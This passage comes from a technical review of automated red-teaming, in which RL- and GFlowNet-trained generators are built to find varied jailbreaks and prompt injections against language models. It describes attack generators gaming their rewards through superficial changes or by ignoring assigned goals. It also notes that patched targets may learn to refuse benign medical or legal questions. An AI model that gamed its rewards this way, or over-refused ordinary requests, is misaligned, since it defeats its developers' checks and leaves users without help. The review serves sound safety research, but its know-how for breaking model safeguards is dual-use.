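| Goals, single attacks | 89 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, sequences | 86 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, sequences, style reward | 79 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

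The second column of figures shows a serious problem with the jailbreak generator, which mostly learned to provoke any harmful reply instead of pursuing its assigned goal. It could earn half the maximum R_success this way, because R_success averaged the score for the assigned goal with the score from a general moderation model. Once the generator ignored the goals, they no longer kept its attacks varied. Most of the remaining gain in variety came from rewarding it for staying near the sample attacks. In single test runs, the rules without this reward gave results close to plain RL.

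Prompt injections were a fairer test of the idea because the rule for the assigned goal was the only measure of success. The generator trained on single attacks succeeded 32% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.56. The one trained on sequences with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time, with a diversity of 0.62. The difference in diversity could be due to chance because runs varied so much. However, only the generator trained on sequences kept producing more varied attacks as it made further attempts at the same goal.

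### Comparisons under common conditions

These papers differ in their models, budgets and training code, so their figures can't be compared directly. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods using the same PPO implementation, with GPT-2 as the generator, GPT-2 models as the targets and 50,000 queries per run. The methods are plain RL, the reward for varied replies, curiosity, DiveR-CT and CALM, which rewards novelty at every token. The benchmark does not include Beutel and colleagues' method.

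Zheng and colleagues found that DiveR-CT was better than curiosity-driven or plain RL at provoking harmful replies while keeping its inputs free of gibberish, and that CALM did about as well as methods that reward novelty once per input. No method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of harm and diversity. However, their version of DiveR-CT limited only gibberish and maximised harm as usual, so the benchmark supports the limit on gibberish but doesn't test the threshold on harm, which was the point of the method.

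The team also tried their own reward, based on how far an input lies from its neighbours among all the inputs generated so far. It did much better than curiosity and DiveR-CT on text continuation and about as well on instruction following. This generator had an advantage because the evaluation used the same diversity score it was trained on.

Curiosity scored about the same without the KL penalty, although the benchmark concludes that the penalty is necessary. The score fell substantially only when the team also removed LoRA, a technique that restricts training to a small set of added weights. The KL weight was only 0.001, so the penalty had little effect to begin with.

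*RedRFT* doesn't cover large or safety-trained targets, where newer work has changed what counts as novel. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that embedding distance doesn't separate how an attack works from what it asks for. It instead rewards a generator for using different strategies and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the request. Against frontier models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest baseline, and its ASR@10 on AdvBench was 98.8%. Counting successful strategies favors a method that trains on a list of strategies, but the high success rate shows that the extra variety didn't come from failed attacks.

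### Superficial novelty and robust targets

Critics of novelty rewards have two complaints: a generator can earn them with superficial changes, and the rewards can crowd out success.

There is good evidence that generators can earn a diversity reward through superficial changes. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity generator's jailbreaks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their measured diversity, and RL-Hammer's generator earned its diversity reward by changing letter case and adding padding. A better embedding model only partly helps, because any difference it detects still earns reward.

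Rewarding variety in strategies directly is a stronger response. He and colleagues keep a dictionary of the strategies behind successful attacks and reward attacks that the dictionary doesn't explain well. Their program adds each successful attack to its collection and updates the dictionary during training, because otherwise the generator could find one new strategy and repeat it for full reward. *CoFiBreak* uses a fixed taxonomy, which doesn't include strategies that emerge during training. Both approaches depend on a language model to recognise when two attacks use the same strategy, so a generator may learn to exploit that model's mistakes too.

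The second complaint follows from adding rewards together. Suppose a familiar kind of attack has an average similarity of 0.5 to earlier inputs, and a harmless, irrelevant input has a similarity of 0.2. If success and novelty in meaning have equal weight, the attack earns more only if it succeeds over 30% of the time. That is easy against a weak target, but against a robust one the generator earns more by writing novel, harmless inputs.

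This seems to have happened when Zhao and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to Llama-2 and Llama-3 targets. With its usual weights, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply while its inputs stayed varied. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged that the weight on novelty may need tuning for each model or task. RL with a novelty reward also failed in tests by Lee and colleagues, which the next section covers.

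DiveR-CT avoids much of this tuning, because the weight λ grows automatically until the generator meets the threshold. On the Llama models, it kept its success rate above the curiosity method's and produced more varied attacks. But many of the sample successes are sarcastic or silly replies to odd requests, such as one about zombies that the judge scored at 99%. Adjusting λ can maintain the success rate the judge reports, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

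A simpler method is to reward novelty only when an attack works. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which trains models on reasoning problems, caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers, because on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than success. Jailbreak-R1's second RL stage has a similar rule. Beutel and colleagues multiply their rewards together, which has nearly the same effect because the factor for a failed attack is close to zero.

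However, these rules bring back the cold-start problem, because if every attempt fails, none earns a novelty reward either. Guo and colleagues avoided this by rewarding variety in an earlier stage without a target, because they found that strict rewards at the start tend to trap the generator in a local optimum. A developer can combine the two approaches by rewarding variety at first whether or not attempts succeed, and later only among successes.

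### What these rewards can do about a skewed seed set

All three methods started from general-purpose models, so their results don't show how well they undo SFT on a narrow set of attacks. The earlier example with families A, B and C gives some idea of what they would have to undo. After SFT on A and B, the generator writes A 39% of the time, B 12.95% and the undiscovered family C 0.05%.

With Hong and colleagues' weights and no novelty rewards, the ideal distribution is about 41% A, 37% B and 22% C, assuming each family can be worded in equally many ways. C would become over 400 times as common as it was after SFT. The novelty rewards would favour C further, since the generator has written so few examples of it. A developer could strengthen this effect by adding the seeds to the history of earlier inputs before RL begins, so that near-copies of the seeds never count as novel.

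However, a novelty reward can only reinforce inputs that the generator writes, and it may never write C. The reward can therefore reduce an overrepresented family more reliably than it can introduce a missing one.

DiveR-CT's threshold addresses a different kind of skew, in which known failures dominate because the judge scores them slightly higher. With β at 0.1 and no entropy bonus, a family that scores 0.99 gains a factor of 6.7 over one that scores 0.80. If λ settles at half the usual weight on harm, the factor falls to 2.6. The threshold has no effect on families the generator never tries.

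Choosing goals in advance can add missing topics but does less to add missing tactics. Goals taken from an archive of human attacks keep the archive's imbalances unless the developer corrects the proportions. If every seed is role-play, the generator may use role-play for each new goal, and a style reward may only teach it to vary the characters. The developer can also put tactics in the instructions, as the NVIDIA team did with its list of disguises, but only tactics that somebody has already thought of.

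## Supervised training after reinforcement learning

The two-stage recipe ends with RL, so the developer keeps the RL-trained generator, however narrow its outputs have become. Alternatively, the developer can use RL to search for inputs that make the current target fail, with a program storing those that work. The developer then discards the RL-trained generator and fine-tunes the version from before RL, using the stored inputs as seeds.

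### Why a store flattens the peaks

Suppose that late in RL the generator writes one question 90% of the time and each of 1,000 other successful questions 0.01% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, it writes the common question about 9,000 times and each of the others once on average. If a store keeps one copy of each successful question, it will contain the common question and about 632 of the others. SFT weights every stored question equally, so its loss is lowest when the generator writes the common question one time in 633, or 0.16% of the time.

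The store also discards the differences in score that RL magnifies, so SFT treats all inputs that passed the filter alike. Because the store covers the whole run, it still contains attacks that worked early in training but disappeared as others became more common.

All of this depends on removing duplicates, because SFT on a store with 9,000 copies of one question would reproduce the peak. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with, because weighting each input equally doesn't flatten a peak made of one tactic in many different wordings. In the earlier example with the SFT model as reference, if every input has different wording, 10,000 attempts put about 7,450 examples of family A in the store, 2,470 of B and ten of the undiscovered C, so equal weights leave C at 0.1%. The developer would have to group the store by kind and draw equally from each group, which would raise C to about a third.

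### GFlowNet training

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used supervised training after a form of RL called GFlowNet (generative flow network) training. GFlowNet training aims to make a model produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward.

Suppose only three inputs are possible, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. A generator that maximises average reward can write the first input every time. A GFlowNet should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The usual loss, called trajectory balance, is

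L(x) = [log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)]²

where R(x) is the reward and Z is a number that training estimates along the way. Z should equal the total reward of all possible inputs, which is 2.0 here. If the generator writes the first input 90% of the time, the expression in brackets is log 2 + log 0.9 − log 0.8, or 0.81. It is above zero, so training makes that input less likely even though it works. An algorithm that only maximises reward has no reason to do this.

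The loss also applies to any input, including ones the current generator wouldn't write. Training can therefore use a replay buffer, a collection of earlier inputs, to train again on rare successes that the generator might otherwise stop producing. Replay doesn't fit PPO naturally because PPO learns from fresh attempts. Kwon and colleagues, following Lee and colleagues, also use embedding similarity to keep many near-copies out of the buffer.

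Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the reward in this approach as

R(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the judge's average score. This is the same expression that gave the ideal solution for RL with a KL penalty. In theory, then, GFlowNet training has the same destination, and two attacks that work equally well keep the odds they had in the reference model. It may be less likely to collapse on the way there, but it doesn't correct a skewed reference model.

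### SFT, then RL, then SFT again

Lee and colleagues' full procedure has three steps:

1. They fine-tune GPT-2 Small, the generator, on an initial set of prompts.
2. They train it against the target with the GFlowNet loss and collect what it finds.
3. They filter the collection for high-scoring attacks, go back to the model from step 1 and fine-tune it on what remains.

So the method still uses a warm start. Yun and colleagues, who follow the same settings closely, describe the first step as a warm-up of 200 updates with 1,024 examples each. Their supervised baseline uses AdvBench and Safety-Dataset, the public lists that produced such weak generators when used alone. These lists are small enough that 200 updates of that size probably go through the seeds many times.

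The main results for Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, were:

| Method | Success on Gemma-2b-it (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 3.94 |
| REINFORCE | 98.45 |
| GFlowNet training, no second supervised stage | 11.57 |
| GFlowNet training, then SFT on the filtered store | 85.16 |

REINFORCE clearly did best on Gemma, but its attacks rarely worked on other models. Its success rate was 0% on nine of ten other targets, while the full method reached 23% to 78%. This is evidently the overfitting to one target described earlier. A developer who tested only on Gemma would have chosen REINFORCE, even though it failed on almost every other target.

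The 11.57% success rate after GFlowNet training is surprisingly low. Training only tripled the odds of success compared with SFT alone, whereas the ideal solution at β = 0.1 could multiply them by thousands. Either the reward had much less weight than β = 0.1 implies, or training stopped well short of the ideal. The low rate didn't matter much, because the generator only had to explore well enough to find some successful attacks, and the filter discards the failures. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would yield over 11,000 successes.

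The generators in the first and last rows both learned by imitation (SFT), yet the first succeeded about 4% of the time and the last 85%. The first was weak because most of its seeds didn't work on the target, not because it learned by imitation. The last generator was trained on seeds that did work.

The second supervised stage took only about two hours, compared with 42 for the RL stage. However, it needs data to train on, and RL with a novelty reward collected none in Lee and colleagues' tests. Yun and colleagues may have had the same problem. For two of their four targets, the spread of results implies that one of the three runs of PPO with a novelty reward failed almost completely.

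Gemma-2b-it dates from 2024 and has about two billion parameters. Yin and colleagues' untrained generator never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra. Against a target that robust, the exploration stage could also leave the store empty, and supervised training afterwards does not help with a cold start.

### Stable-GFlowNet

In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues published Stable-GFlowNet, which tries to fix the exploration stage itself. They blame much of the collapse in earlier GFlowNets on Z. There are too many possible texts to add up all their rewards, so training has to estimate Z from samples, and a bad estimate can hide a collapse. If the estimate in the three-input example is 1 instead of the correct 2, a generator that writes the first input 80% of the time has zero loss on that input. The collapse can then show up in the loss only when the generator occasionally writes one of the other two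 inputs.

Their loss compares two inputs at a time, so Z cancels:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

The average of this loss over pairs is twice the variance of log π(x) − log R(x). The variance is zero only if that difference is the same for every input, which means the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The ideal solution is therefore the same as for trajectory balance.

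The team also made training ignore pairs with similar rewards, because the target's replies and the judge's scores vary from one attempt to the next. At the setting they report, a pair counts only if one reward is at least about 1.65 times the other. They stopped multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability, and now use that model only to reject gibberish. The check uses the seven least likely tokens in each attack, which avoids penalising an attack just for being long.

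That last change matters most when the seed set is skewed. In theory, if the generator has found two attacks that earn the same reward, it now writes them equally often, even if the SFT model was 1,000 times as likely to write one as the other. The seeds still affect which attacks the generator tries.

The generator was the Qwen2.5-1.5B model already fine-tuned on the two public lists, and the target was its instruction-tuned version. Each method made 1,024 attempts:

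| Method | Success (%) | Unique attacks | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5 | 21 | 0.72 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.8 | 4 | – |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 75 | 0.80 |
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 93.8 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 134 | 0.48 |

The number of "unique attacks" is the number of clusters of similar successful attacks. Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many unique attacks as the older GFlowNet, at about the same success rate. But its mean embedding distance was lower than that of few-shot prompting, which found 21 unique attacks in total. This is another example of how little mean embedding distance reveals about coverage.

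The cluster count also has problems, so the team repeated it for one set of attacks with three clustering methods. Stable-GFlowNet had 107, 81 and 88 clusters, and the older GFlowNet had 15, 18 and 15. Even with the least favourable method, Stable-GFlowNet had four and a half times as many. The difference is smaller in the judge's categories, where Stable-GFlowNet covered seven types of harm and the older GFlowNet covered four.

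Most of the proportional gain came from changing how the team used the reference model, not from the new loss. With the old trajectory-balance loss, replacing the multiplication with the gibberish filter raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring similar rewards raised it to 121. Replacing Z with the mean or median of each batch worked about as well as comparing pairs, giving 106 and 110 unique attacks respectively, but comparing pairs also makes it possible to ignore small differences in reward.

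Kwon and colleagues describe their GFlowNet baseline as trajectory balance with a replay buffer and don't mention a second supervised stage. Their own method, Stable-GFlowNet, also ends with RL. The comparison therefore shows that exploration can be made much broader. It doesn't show whether Stable-GFlowNet beats Lee and colleagues' complete method, or whether adding SFT at the end would improve Stable-GFlowNet.

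The attacks transferred to some newer models. On gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, about 51% succeeded, and the successful attacks fell into 90 clusters. (The paper prints 0.51 in a column of percentages, but 0.51% of 1,024 attempts is only five successes, too few to form 90 clusters, so the figure must be a fraction.) On Llama-3.2-3B, the average success rate was 15%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs, so transfer may depend heavily on which attacks a run finds.

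### Active Attacks: making old failures stop paying

Yun and colleagues left the GFlowNet loss alone and changed the target. Their method runs for 5,000 updates. After every 1,000, it does the following:

- The program takes all the successful attacks found so far, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the target on them.
- It resets the generator to the SFT model and empties the replay buffer, so that the generator doesn't keep returning to its old favourites.
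- It keeps a separate store of successes from every round.

After the last round, the team fine-tunes a generator on the combined store. This supervised stage is important because each round's generator has learned only what worked on that round's target.

Patching helps when thousands of differently worded attacks share a tactic, which equal weights cannot address. If the target learns to refuse that tactic in general, none of the variants earns a reward in the next round. In the earlier example with families A and B fixed, a weak penalty was enough for the undiscovered family C to dominate the ideal generator's output. MART also alternated between attacking and patching, but it had to derive each new attack from an earlier success, whereas here the generator starts afresh each time.

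Yun and colleagues used the same generator and target models as Kwon and colleagues, though a different version of the judge. They compared their method with Lee and colleagues' recipe, this time including the second supervised stage. To test coverage, they trained copies of the target on 1,024 attacks from each method and then attacked the copies:

| Attacks from | Original target (%) | Target trained on GFlowNet attacks (%) | Target trained on Active Attacks (%) |
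|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, then SFT | 90.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Active Attacks | 77.4 | 31.3 | 0.8 |

The new generator does worse on the original target, as expected if some of its attempts go toward harder failures. But nearly a third of its attacks succeed against a target trained to resist the older method, while almost none of the older method's attacks succeed against a target trained to resist the new generator.

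In its ICML 2026 version, *Active Attacks* describes the step from 0.07% to 31.28% as a relative gain of more than 400 times. That ratio is close to meaningless because the two figures come from different attackers facing different targets. Also, 0.07% of the 3,072 attacks in three runs is about two attacks, and one more success would have lowered the ratio to roughly 300.

The 31.3% is also an average of very uneven runs, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points. The runs against Gemma-3-4B were more extreme. They averaged 26%, but the reported spread is consistent with two runs in which almost nothing got through and one in which about 79% did. Averaged over all four targets, the figures were 28% in one direction and 0.24% in the other, so it is believable that the first is higher, though not by how much.

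Yun and colleagues don't count unique attacks, so their method can't be compared with Stable-GFlowNet, which found 134. They report that its attacks covered six of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while the sample attacks from the older GFlowNet all concerned private information. Diversity rose with each round and levelled off after about five. Patching added 78 minutes to a run of over 22 hours. Adding patching to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty reward also produced stronger attackers than the unpatched versions in the same kind of cross-test.

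The paper gives two success rates for Active Attacks on the same original target, 77.4% in one place and 87.35% in another. It lists the 87.35% figure, with an identical spread, for two different judges, so at least one of those entries may be a copying error.

### Seeds found by exploration and seeds inherited

Yun and colleagues' baselines allow a direct comparison of seeds from public lists with seeds found by exploration. Against the original Qwen target, a generator fine-tuned only on the public lists succeeded 0.6% of the time, while generators fine-tuned on found seeds succeeded 77% to 91% of the time. Found seeds have already passed a test on the current target, so none is obsolete when SFT begins, and the developer knows how each one scored.

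Inherited seeds can still contain tactics that a small generator might not find by exploring on its own. Li and colleagues' generator transferred to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only when its seeds came from real users, some of whom had probably written jailbreaks. A developer can test inherited attacks on the target and add the ones that work to the store, in whatever proportion seems useful.

It is also unclear how much the seeds found during RL depend on the original ones. Every version of the method here starts RL from a generator already trained to imitate known harmful prompts, and neither Kwon and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues reports a run without that first stage. If that stage narrows the range of prompts the generator tries, the store of found seeds will be narrower too. Resetting the generator to the SFT model after each patch also restores the same initial tendencies, even though the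 rewards have changed.

A store reliably keeps rare finds, but it doesn't make them more likely. Yun and colleagues' settings allow up to 640,000 attempts in a run. A kind of failure that makes up one in 2,000 of the generator's inputs would almost certainly appear, and would stay in the store even if the generator stopped producing it during RL. A kind that makes up one in ten million has a 94% chance of never appearing, unless training happens to make it more common.

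Some failures can't be found with any number of attempts. Yun and colleagues limit each attack to 20 tokens and each reply to 30, which rules out long role-play, most prompt injections and attacks that develop over a conversation. Kwon and colleagues also list the restriction to single-message attacks as a limitation. Neither their generator nor any other they tested found attacks that the judge classed as sexual crimes. The team suspects that the judge labels such attacks as violent crime, so the generators may have produced some that were counted in the wrong category.

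The judge's mistakes are a more serious problem, because equal weighting gives a false success the same influence as a real one. Suppose 1% of the generator's inputs cause real failures and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A third of the stored successes are then false. If patching cuts the rate of real failures to 0.1% while the judge's error rate stays the same, 83% of new entries will be false.

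Examples from Yun and colleagues suggest that this happens. Their list of successful attacks includes questions about the standard treatment for tetanus and Spain's laws against assault, and a request for a US senator's phone number. The target's answers look harmless. Active Attacks adds such prompts to the store and also trains the target to refuse them. The patched model did about as well as the original on six general benchmarks, but tests of school science and arithmetic provide little evidence about whether it now refuses ordinary medical or legal questions.

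Unlike the RL-trained generator, the store is a list that people can read. Before the final SFT, reviewers can check a sample from each cluster, delete the false successes and see which tactics are most common. Taking five attacks from each of 134 clusters gives 670 short texts, which one person could read in a day or two.
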